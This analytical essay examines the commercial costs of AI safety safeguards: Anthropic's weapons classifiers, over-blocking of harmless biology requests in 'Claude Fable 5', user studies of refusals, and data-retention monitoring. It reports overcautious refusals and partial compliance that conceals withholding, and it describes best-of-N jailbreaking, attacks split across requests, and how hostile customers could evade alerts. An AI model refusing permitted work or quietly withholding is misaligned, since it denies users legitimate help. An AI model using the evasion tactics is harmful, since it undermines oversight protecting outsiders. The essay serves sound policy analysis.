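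A refusal rate also depends partly on the developer, who decides how high a classifier's score must be to trigger a block. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests and more harmless ones. To compare their designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the systems flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent of Anthropic's live traffic. The same classifier can therefore flag more than twice as large a share of one set of ordinary requests as of another.

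The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Refusals fell more than sevenfold from the 0.38 points of early 2025 to the latest 0.05 percent, but only by about a third compared with the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design. The latest system also flags slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, so some of the reduction in computing power came in exchange for a few more interruptions.

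Most requests in both WildChat and the live traffic have nothing to do with biology. The researchers noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. These extra flags would barely change an average over all traffic, but a chemist would notice them quickly.

### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, with much broader classifiers that covered offensive hacking as well as biology. Anthropic set them to block almost every biology question. It said at launch that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests and trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

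A session contains many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05 percent. If a typical session had 30 requests and each affected session had one block, a 5 percent session rate would mean that about 0.17 percent of requests were blocked, more than three times the rate Anthropic measured in December. Affected sessions may well have had several blocks, which would make the rate higher.

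Anthropic softened the blocks by sending blocked requests to a weaker fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, instead of refusing them. Blocked customers still got an answer, but from a less capable model. The difference was large for security work. Anthropic found that the unrestricted version scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about the same as Opus 4.8.

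Companies that build their own software on Claude had to request the fallback in every call, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). A call without that request returns an empty refusal.

At launch, Anthropic charged nothing for the input if a classifier stopped a request before Fable 5 had written anything. It also covered most of the cost of switching a blocked customer to another model. The new model normally has to read and store the whole conversation again, at 1.25 times the usual input price or more. Anthropic charged a tenth of the usual price instead, so switching during a conversation of 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text used for billing) cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input rather than at least 125,000.

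By September the terms for biologists were worse. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers now pay for a biology block even when they get no output, and then pay for the weaker model's answer. Security blocks are still free if they come before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and applies only to categories with few false positives. If so, few honest customers pay it, but those who do are charged Fable 5's price for a request blocked by mistake.

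One block can also affect the rest of a conversation. If the conversation uses the fallback, Anthropic sends later requests straight to the weaker model for roughly an hour, because the stronger one would probably block them again. Suppose a customer sends 25 requests in one conversation within an hour, and a classifier blocks the fifth. Only 4 percent of the requests were blocked, but the weaker model answered that request and the 20 after it, so the safeguard changed what the customer got in 21 cases out of 25, or 84 percent. The trigger rate as defined earlier is the 84 percent.

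### Who gets blocked

An average block rate can hide the fact that most blocks fall on a few people. For example, suppose a developer has 100,000 customers who each send 100 requests a month, and its classifiers block 0.1 percent of all requests. Suppose also that 1 percent of the customers work in biology or security, and that they receive 95 percent of the blocks.

| Customers | Number | Requests | Blocks | Share blocked |
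|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and security | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,500 | 9.5% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 9,900,000 | 500 | 0.005% |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The general rule is

a group's rate = average rate × (its share of blocks ÷ its share of requests)

which gives 0.1% × (0.95 ÷ 0.01) = 9.5%. If blocks fall at random within each group, a biologist who sends 20 requests in a day has an 86 percent chance of meeting at least one. For a customer outside the two fields the chance is about one in a thousand.

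Concentration also limits the damage. If the whole group left, this developer would lose 1 percent of its customers, and about 1 percent of its revenue if they pay the same as everyone else. The loss is larger when the blocked person influences other people's purchases. A bank's security team may account for a tiny part of the bank's use of Claude and still have a say in whether the bank uses Claude at all. If the bank is one of Anthropic's few very large customers, losing it could cost far more than losing the thousand specialists in the example.

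Fable 5 at launch was more extreme than this example, since almost every biology question triggered the fallback. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, complained that the safeguards stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist also suspected that a history of interest in biology could get every question refused. The post is one angry critic's account, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms much of the first complaint, listing lab results, symptoms and educational questions among the things an August update would unblock. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic was advertising the model for drug discovery while rerouting questions about biological and chemical research to an earlier model.

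Software developers also complained. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Perla's business benefits when customers use several suppliers, and he didn't say how many moved. Still, his remark is the closest to direct evidence that Fable 5's classifiers cost Anthropic sales.

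The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. The update seems to have made the safeguard less disruptive without weakening it.

Professional biologists gained much less from the update. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. If biologists had accounted for 15 of every 100 fallbacks at launch, the update could have removed the other 85 without helping them at all. In the same announcement, Anthropic called biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to improve the world. So for at least two months it kept its best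 public model from the customers it most wanted to serve, which is evidence against the fair-weather reading.

The September change to the security classifiers is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because customers could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, although not to write code that exploits them. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities before they can repair them, but attackers also start by finding them. Anthropic permitted this previously forbidden activity within three months of the launch and after prominent complaints. Some of the 60 percent reduction therefore comes from looser rules, even if the new rules are more sensible.

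### Heavy safeguards for the riskiest tasks

A common reply to worries about competition is that a developer doesn't have to apply an expensive safeguard to everything. If it treats only a small share of tasks with great care, the average cost rises by

share of tasks × (cost multiple − 1)

If the careful treatment costs 100 times as much and covers one task in a thousand, the total cost rises by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9 percent. Banks similarly let only a few trusted employees move money directly and make the others send requests. Anthropic also does this with its classifiers, running a probe that needs little computing power on everything and a more demanding check on about a twentieth. The argument is sound for computing power, and the fall in overhead since 2025 supports it.

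A small share of affected requests is weaker evidence that lost sales will be small, because that loss depends much more on how much money the risky tasks bring in than on how many there are. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns drug discovery, but the companies that send those requests provide 8 percent of revenue. If heavy restrictions drive away half of that spending, the developer loses 4 percent of its revenue. The skills that make a model dangerous in biology are largely the ones that make it useful there. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose development began with toxic components of snake venom.

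The argument also depends on finding the risky tasks accurately. If one request in ten million comes from someone planning a biological attack, a classifier that flags one request in 2,000 will flag 5,000 of those ten million, and at least 4,999 of the flagged requests will be harmless. Many will come from people whose work resembles the dangerous kind, so the careful treatment affects a whole profession.

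Whether those people accept it depends on how the extra care benefits them. A bank that asks an AI agent to move its main customer database would probably pay for a slower, more thoroughly checked agent, because the checks protect the bank from a harmful mistake. A vaccine researcher gets no comparable benefit from a weapons classifier.

For professionals, Anthropic checks the customer once instead of judging every request. It has done this on a small scale since May 2025, when it said it gave some users access without the weapons classifiers after manually reviewing their organisation's legitimacy and security. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes larger programmes through which life scientists and security teams can apply for advanced capabilities. Applying is easy for a drug company but hard for a student or a two-person start-up, so vetting works best for well-funded customers. Customers can't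 simply negotiate the classifiers away, though. Some businesses can temporarily use Anthropic's strongest public models without Anthropic storing their data, but according to *Covered Models* the classifiers still run on all their traffic.

### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

The safety of exemptions depends on how well the exempted people are vetted, and in August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had accidentally exempted about 50,000 people. They worked for outside companies that Anthropic pays to produce training data by talking with its models and rating the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the biological classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The contractors generated about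 133 million exchanges in that time.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic did not receive the usual record of suspicious conversations. The outside companies had screened the workers, and Anthropic concluded that many of those companies could not have stopped even an ordinary would-be weapon maker from getting hired.

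Anthropic then had one of its models search everything people had typed during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to test the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found a few conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also said that the discovery makes it more likely that other failures of the same kind exist undetected.

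The lapse did not come from competition for customers, since the contractors weren't buying anything and the classifiers kept running on paid traffic. But it shows how little customers know about whether such a safeguard is working. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly eightfold during the months of the gap, and customers could not have punished the company for a fault that its own staff had missed.

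Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed real-time classifiers and the manual vetting of exempt users among its protections. It rated the risk that Anthropic's models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap was open at the time, so even a very careful customer would have been misled. Anthropic has since raised that rating to "low", a correction that rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described as quiet. As of August, nobody outside the company had independently audited either report, so a bank that wanted to reward good weapons safeguards had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

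By contrast, when the Fable 5 classifiers blocked too much, customers noticed in their own work and complained, and Anthropic retrained the biology classifier within two months. Classifiers that block too little don't inconvenience any customer, and these ones stayed off for eleven months. If that difference is typical, a company's safeguards could loosen over the years without anyone there deciding to loosen them, because customers report only the mistake of blocking too much.

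Disclosing the lapse didn't bring any visible punishment either. Anthropic sold its shares three months later at a price above its planned range. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz did not include the lapse among his explanations. He thought somewhat better of the company after reading its account. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. That is a kind of reward, though it came from a commentator who follows AI safety closely, not from a customer.

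The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's disclosure therefore makes it look worse than companies that may have the same gap but haven't looked for it or haven't disclosed it. An outside audit of every large developer would remove that disadvantage. The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board can also demand a review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so by August.

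## Experiments on how people react to refusals

Anthropic's weapons classifiers now interrupt very few ordinary requests, so their competitive cost depends mostly on how much the company loses each time they block a request. A lab could estimate this loss from its own accounts. Researchers outside the labs have measured how much people dislike refusals and, in a few cases, whether people stop chatting after one.

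### Refusals compared with wrong answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 factual questions each, on subjects such as health and law. Prepared answers then appeared as if a chatbot were typing them. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 answers were refusals. Half of the rest were correct and half were deliberately wrong. A refusal was the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question", either alone or with a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5.

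Participants liked correct answers best, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Adding a reason raised the score from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, a rise that could be due to chance.

Groups that met refusals rated the other answers, both correct and wrong, about the same as the group that met none. At the end, they also gave the whole system similar ratings for usefulness, trust and willingness to use it again. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a quarter of a point between two groups. People who strongly dislike uncertainty, however, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher.

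Participants also did not find the refusing systems' remaining answers more accurate. This is weak evidence against the idea that visible refusals help sell a model.

A refusal that protects outsiders can imply that the customer is up to something, unlike one that admits ignorance. People's preference for a poor answer over none probably applies to both kinds, because the customer gets no answer either way. If so, Anthropic's fallback in Fable 5 makes commercial sense, since the customer still gets an answer from a weaker model. Giving a reason is less certain to help with safety refusals, because the reason could sound like an accusation, which "I found conflicting information" does not.

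The stable overall ratings are reassuring, because even the group with two refusals met them more than 200 times as often as Anthropic's classifiers flagged ordinary traffic in December 2025. But the result is hard to generalise. The researchers chose the questions and paid people to go through all 18, so participants lost nothing when one went unanswered, whereas a programmer with a deadline would.

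### Softer ways of refusing

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals on safety grounds in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They asked 480 people to rate eight exchanges each, 3,840 in all, on 7-point scales. Every question looked innocent, but the researchers gave participants a motive to adopt for asking it. For a question about how vaccines work, a participant might play a medical student with an assignment or a speechwriter planning to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful.

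The chatbot gave one of five kinds of response. The least familiar is partial compliance, which offers general information without usable details and never mentions that it is holding anything back. The average ratings implied by the researchers' regression were:

| Response | Satisfaction (1–7) | Willingness to use again (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 |
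| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for a flat refusal. Participants judged a response mainly by whether it matched what they expected, and partial compliance at least looks like an answer. The choice of questions also helped, since a general overview gives most of what anyone asking how vaccines work wants. A chemist who needs an exact temperature would find partial compliance much less satisfying. Partial compliance is also less honest, and customers who don't know that a model is withholding something can't apply for fuller access.

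The motive hardly affected the average ratings because two opposite effects almost cancelled out. Participants with a bad motive rated full answers about half a point higher than the others did, but rated refusals lower. A developer therefore shouldn't expect users with bad motives to appreciate a correct refusal. The participants were only playing a part, though, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took it. For those with a harmless motive, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by only about 0.8 points, while a flat refusal still lowered it by 3.1.

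### Votes between rival answers

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 of these comparisons. It separated ethical refusals, in which the model declines on grounds of safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, in which the model lacks some ability or information.

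| Answer | Share of votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer | Penalty after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% | 21 points |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% | 37 points |

The adjustment accounts for which models were competing, how long the answers were, and how closely they matched the question. An ordinary answer won only 36 percent of the time because voters could also declare a tie.

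Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of votes on requests that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and 7 percent on the rest. But 70 percent of the ethical refusals answered requests that the tool did not flag, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Most of the penalty therefore came from refusals that did not obviously protect anyone, and a developer could avoid many of those without exposing outsiders to more risk.

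Claude may be especially exposed to the ethical penalty. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals, compared with 70 percent across all the models tested. These figures are only loosely comparable to Pasch's, though, because Pasch also counted a bare "I cannot help with that" as ethical if the request was for something like hacking.

The penalty for refusing looks about as large as it can in a Chatbot Arena vote, because the rival's answer is already on the screen and choosing it takes no effort. Even so, ethical refusals made up only 2.7 percent of answers, so a penalty of 37 percentage points on each lowers the overall share of votes won by only about 1 point.

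*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same website to estimate how refusals affect market share. Companies that keep their models private had better models and larger shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino concluded that imposing the same rules on every model could strengthen the private developers. That fits the earlier point that a safeguard puts a developer at almost no competitive disadvantage when every developer uses it.

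### Whether people leave

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people did after a refusal in real conversations with 15 models. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

There was enough data for a precise estimate in 13 cases, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, there was no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to about 13 and then 10 points in two later versions.

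A simple comparison would have exaggerated some of these losses, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev adjusted for the request. Users who stay may still be dissatisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78 percent of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

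For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky requests. Ordinary users may be more easily put off by refusals, and they make up most of a lab's customers.

People who end a conversation don't necessarily cancel their account. They may give up on one question and come back an hour later with another, and Kireyev can't track that with his data. He cites an earlier study of a bank's chatbot in which a single failure preceded about 45 percent of long-term abandonments. That figure doesn't give the loss per trigger, which depends on the share of people who leave after meeting a failure. This share could be tiny even if every departing customer had met one.

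### How buyers switch

Switching models is easiest on a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use there from January to April 2025. Strong new models gained most of their users within a few weeks, and popular programming and chat apps each used several models at once. Such an app can send a refused request to another company's model and keep sending its other requests to the first. The company whose model refused then loses the revenue from that one request, but its competitor also gets a chance to show what its model can do.

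Buyers were also more loyal than one would expect given how easy it is to switch models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much per input token and scored 60 percent on a programming test, against Gemini's 73. When Anthropic released it, users switched from the previous Claude but not noticeably from other companies' models. Customers who accept a much higher price for a model they like will probably put up with an occasional refusal. However, Fradkin had no data on refusals, and OpenRouter's customers lean heavily towards programming and role-play.

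Some differences between business buyers and survey participants reduce the loss from refusals, and others increase it. The employee who meets a refusal seldom chooses the supplier, and changing supplier means testing the company's software again. Some businesses even want refusals. A shop, for example, doesn't want its chatbot explaining explosives. On the other hand, a person can rephrase a refused question, while an automated program may stop, and the company's own customers then see the failure. Kireyev points out that companies building on another developer's model can't adjust its refusals. If the refusals become a nuisance, these companies have to add a second supplier or leave.

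### A rough estimate of the loss per trigger

For a customer who pays for each request, the loss is roughly

loss per trigger = price of the blocked request + chance that the block makes the customer leave × the customer's spending over the next year

The lowest plausible figure is the price of the request alone. Loyalty data give a rough ceiling. Take the invented customer from the cost formula, who spends $100 a month on one-cent requests and has one in 1,000 blocked. That is 10 blocks a month, or 120 a year. In the 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, 11 percent of companies had changed supplier within a year for any reason. If blocks caused every one of those departures, each block would carry a chance of

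0.11 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.09%

of losing the customer, which is worth about $1.10 when the customer spends $1,200 a year. The loss per trigger would then lie between one cent and about $1.10, or between 1 and 110 times the price of the blocked request. The earlier assumption that one block in 1,000 drives a customer away was therefore at the top of the range.

| Share of departures caused by blocks | Loss per trigger | Customers lost per year |
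|---|---|---|
| None | $0.01 | 0% |
| One in ten | $0.12 | 1.1% |
| All | $1.11 | 11% |

The middle row is a guess, and none of the studies can confirm it. A lab that grew 1.1 points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical rival would take about 63 years to fall to half the rival's size. At 11 points a year, it would take about six. Most of the experimental evidence points towards the lower half of the range for ordinary customers, since people disliked refusals intensely but usually carried on anyway.

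The ceiling is approximate because Menlo's figure leaves out companies that moved only part of their work to a rival, as Fradkin's data suggest many can, and people who were refused during a free trial and never paid. The figure also describes companies, while the hypothetical customer could be an individual. If blocks were half as frequent, the same number of departures would raise the ceiling to about $2.20 per block.

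A single average may be the wrong way to measure how refusals affect specialists. A biologist who has one request in ten blocked probably keeps paying until deciding that the model is useless for the job, rather than growing slightly more likely to leave with each block. The lab would then lose almost no revenue from the first few blocks and the whole account after a later one. The experiments with 18 questions were too short to show this.

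Very large customers also make the average unstable. If complaints about blocks raised the chance of losing one of Anthropic's five largest customers by one percentage point, the expected revenue loss over nine months would be about $17 million.

A lab could narrow the range by using Kireyev's method, which costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, to study cancelled accounts as well as abandoned chats. The method works poorly for strict safeguards because it needs a model that sometimes answers the same requests it refuses at other times. It gave no precise estimate for a version of Llama 2 that refused 68 percent of risky requests. For a classifier with a fixed threshold, a lab could instead compare the share of customers still paying a year later among those whose requests scored just above the threshold and those whose requests scored just below it.

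## Two Claude Fable 5 safeguards revised after customers objected

A developer can lose customers over a safeguard that blocks no requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required every business using the model to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. Many of them avoided the model, and twelve weeks after the launch Anthropic announced a different arrangement.

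ZDR is a safeguard for buyers. Anthropic took it away from users of its best model so it could catch attackers, whose victims may have no connection with the company. The interests of buyers and outsiders therefore conflicted directly.

### Why checking one request at a time misses some attacks

Anthropic's classifiers read each request as it arrives and don't need to store it. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, and reserves the right to store content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

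This kind of check works badly against someone who keeps trying. Anthropic's example in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A reviewer who could see all 300 together would spot the attempt at once.

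Other attacks consist of steps that look harmless on their own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Security staff ask such questions every day.

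Suppose 2 percent of an honest security team's requests look mildly suspicious, compared with 30 percent of an attacker's. An alarm that went off at every suspicious request would flag one in 50 of the honest team's requests. An alarm that went off only when at least four of 20 requests were suspicious would catch 89 percent of attackers and flag only about 0.06 percent of honest teams.

Anthropic already kept the verdicts, so it could count verdicts like this without storing any conversations. Stored text lets a system read requests together and find, for instance, that the software in a question on Monday belongs to the company in a question on Thursday. It also lets Anthropic search old traffic for an attack method it has just learned about.

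The length of storage matters too. If the attacker in the example spreads the 20 requests evenly over three months, only about seven fall in any 30 days, and the chance of finding four suspicious ones among them drops from 89 percent to 13 percent. Anthropic argued that it needed to store data for a meaningful period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the company hadn't shown 30 days was the right length.

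Retention also protects the customers. A thief who steals a company's access key can use Claude to attack that company's systems or staff, and each of the thief's requests may look like the company's own. According to rud.is, Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests. A bank that understood this would have had a selfish reason to accept the rule.

There is good evidence that attacks of this kind happen, but less evidence that they happen on the models the rule covered. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) documents the operation, and every case in it from December 2025 to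 August 2026 involved the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on Mythos, the restricted version of the same model. WDBO mentions one exception of another kind, a covert campaign to copy a model's abilities.

Anthropic credits its other safeguards for the clean record. Fable had also been on sale for only about two of those nine months, and it was expensive. Either way, the attacks Anthropic could document came from models that customers could still use with zero retention.

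### Who declined the model

The rule made no difference to most people, because Anthropic already stored the conversations of individual subscribers and of businesses that used its ordinary chat application. A business with ZDR that wanted Fable 5 had to switch on retention for the part of its account that would use the model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by analysts at the research firm Forrester, described the requirement as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. That is accurate for Fable 5, but Anthropic left ZDR in force for its other models, so customers who avoided Fable 5 kept everything their contracts had promised.

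Anthropic employees could not read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did so. After 30 days Anthropic deleted everything except flagged material and anything the law required it to keep. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

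Many businesses declined anyway, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because running its test would have given Anthropic the secret reasoning puzzles it uses to test models. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which resells the model through its cloud service, told its employees the day after the launch not to use it for work. No public source lists the companies that refused or gives the value of the business they took elsewhere.

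Help Net Security explains that to accept the rule, a regulated company such as a bank or law firm would have had to notify its own customers that Anthropic now held data, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Many such firms also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and those rules did not authorize Anthropic's reviewers to see them.

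Some people whose records were in those conversations were also outsiders. A hospital's patients don't buy anything from Anthropic, and they are safer if Anthropic never has their files. A court can also demand data that a company has stored. During a copyright suit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never stored their conversations. The rule therefore added a small risk for some outsiders to reduce a larger but less certain risk for others.

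In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Within five days, a competitor had declined to follow. Anthropic's warning about competitors is close to the fourth step of the constraint asymmetry.

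### OpenAI's offer and the September reversal

On 19 August OpenAI promised that eligible business customers could keep using its best models with zero data retention. In its announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI said that some recent models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which many organisations could not accept. It did not name Anthropic.

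OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting attacks spread over many requests. A customer's conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the activity, but its staff never see the conversation. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer, who may appeal and choose to share the text. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which American law requires OpenAI to report.

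So OpenAI was competing over how it would monitor its customers, without offering to stop. It was also selling an unfinished system, which only a few early customers were testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's central claim until it published a technical paper, which it planned to do in September.

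Customers' objections, rather than OpenAI's offer, probably led Anthropic to start work on a similar system well before 19 August, though the offer made the work more urgent. Bloomberg reported only a day after the offer that Anthropic was working on the system. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including all the American banks that regulators class as globally important, and consulting that many companies would have taken more than a day.

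On 1 September Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses would be able to store the monitored data in their own cloud, under their own keys. EFS was not ready, so Anthropic, which had called stored data essential 18 days earlier, gave eligible customers full zero retention on Fable 5 and its new successor, Fable 5.1, in the meantime.

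This interim arrangement is the strongest evidence of erosion in the episode. If Anthropic had believed the safeguard essential, it could have made the objectors wait for EFS, as it had made them wait all summer. Instead, it let them in without the safeguard. Customers could use the exemption only for their own internal applications, although some companies that build products on Claude could extend it to their own eligible customers. Anthropic could withdraw the exemption at any time, and the real-time classifiers and usage rules still applied to all traffic. In late November the exemption was still available and also covered Fable 5.2.

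### What monitoring survived

Anthropic began releasing EFS on Monday 23 November, four days after its shares started trading. Metz described how it works in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own cloud account. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert. The customer decides how to respond, and Anthropic can't open the data behind the alert.

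The alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. Companies can feed them into the software their security staff already use to track threats. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the cloud provider operates the whole system, and no data leaves its environment. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the provider's can read the conversations.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the conversations | Automated search across stored conversations | Who can read a flagged one |
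|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention before June 2026 | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Default rule since June 2026 | Anthropic or the cloud provider, 30 days | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Interim exemption from September 2026 | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| EFS from November 2026 | The customer, 30 days | Yes | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's preview | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer's staff |

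The June rule remains the default. Organisations must apply and qualify for EFS, and they choose separately whether to keep the data in their own storage, hold the keys and exclude Anthropic's human reviewers. Everyone else's Fable conversations are still stored for 30 days, and an Anthropic reviewer may read any that are flagged.

For customers who adopt EFS in full, Anthropic has kept the automated search but can no longer look at the conversations itself. A person who reads a flagged conversation can usually tell an attacker from a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, but that person now has to work for the customer. Help Net Security told security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff."

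### When the customer is the source of the harm

Moving the review to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's key. The customer is then the victim, so it wants the attack to stop, and it knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal. A bank, for example, can ask the employee whose account was used.

It works less well if the customer's own AI agent breaks into somebody else's system. Pogorelec lists such break-ins among the things EFS should detect. The customer would want to stop the agent, but admitting the break-in could expose the customer to a lawsuit. The company that owns the other system would want to know immediately, but the published design doesn't require the customer to tell it.

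The worst case is a customer that intends the harm, such as a criminal group using a front company. The alert then goes to the attackers, who learn which pattern triggered it and can change their behavior. Only Anthropic's own alert still protects outsiders, and that alert does not include the conversation.

Anthropic could close the account on the strength of the alert alone, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose 5,000 organisations use EFS and one is a front for criminals. If the software catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags one honest organisation in 1,000, Anthropic can expect about five false alerts and 0.9 true ones. The share of alerts that are real is

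0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 5) ≈ 15%

Under the June rule, a reviewer could have sorted these six cases in an afternoon. Now Anthropic must either ask each customer for an explanation, which a criminal will readily give, or cut off several honest businesses for every dishonest one. Large customers bring in most of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to accept the explanation. The constraint asymmetry predicts this kind of commercial pressure, and the public would not see it.

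Anthropic approves organisations before they can use EFS, which reduces the danger considerably, because a large American bank is very unlikely to harbour a cybercrime gang. A gang that opens an ordinary account falls under the default rule, with Anthropic's reviewers. The arrangement therefore relaxes human review mostly for the lowest-risk customers.

That protection weakens as the programme grows. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, and it must rely more on others' vetting the further it is from the end user. It has already found such vetting too weak once, among the contractors who worked without biological classifiers.

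An independent auditor could settle some of this, for example by testing what happens when a hostile customer deletes its logs or withdraws its encryption key. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published such an audit when they announced their designs.

### A cheaper safeguard or a weaker one

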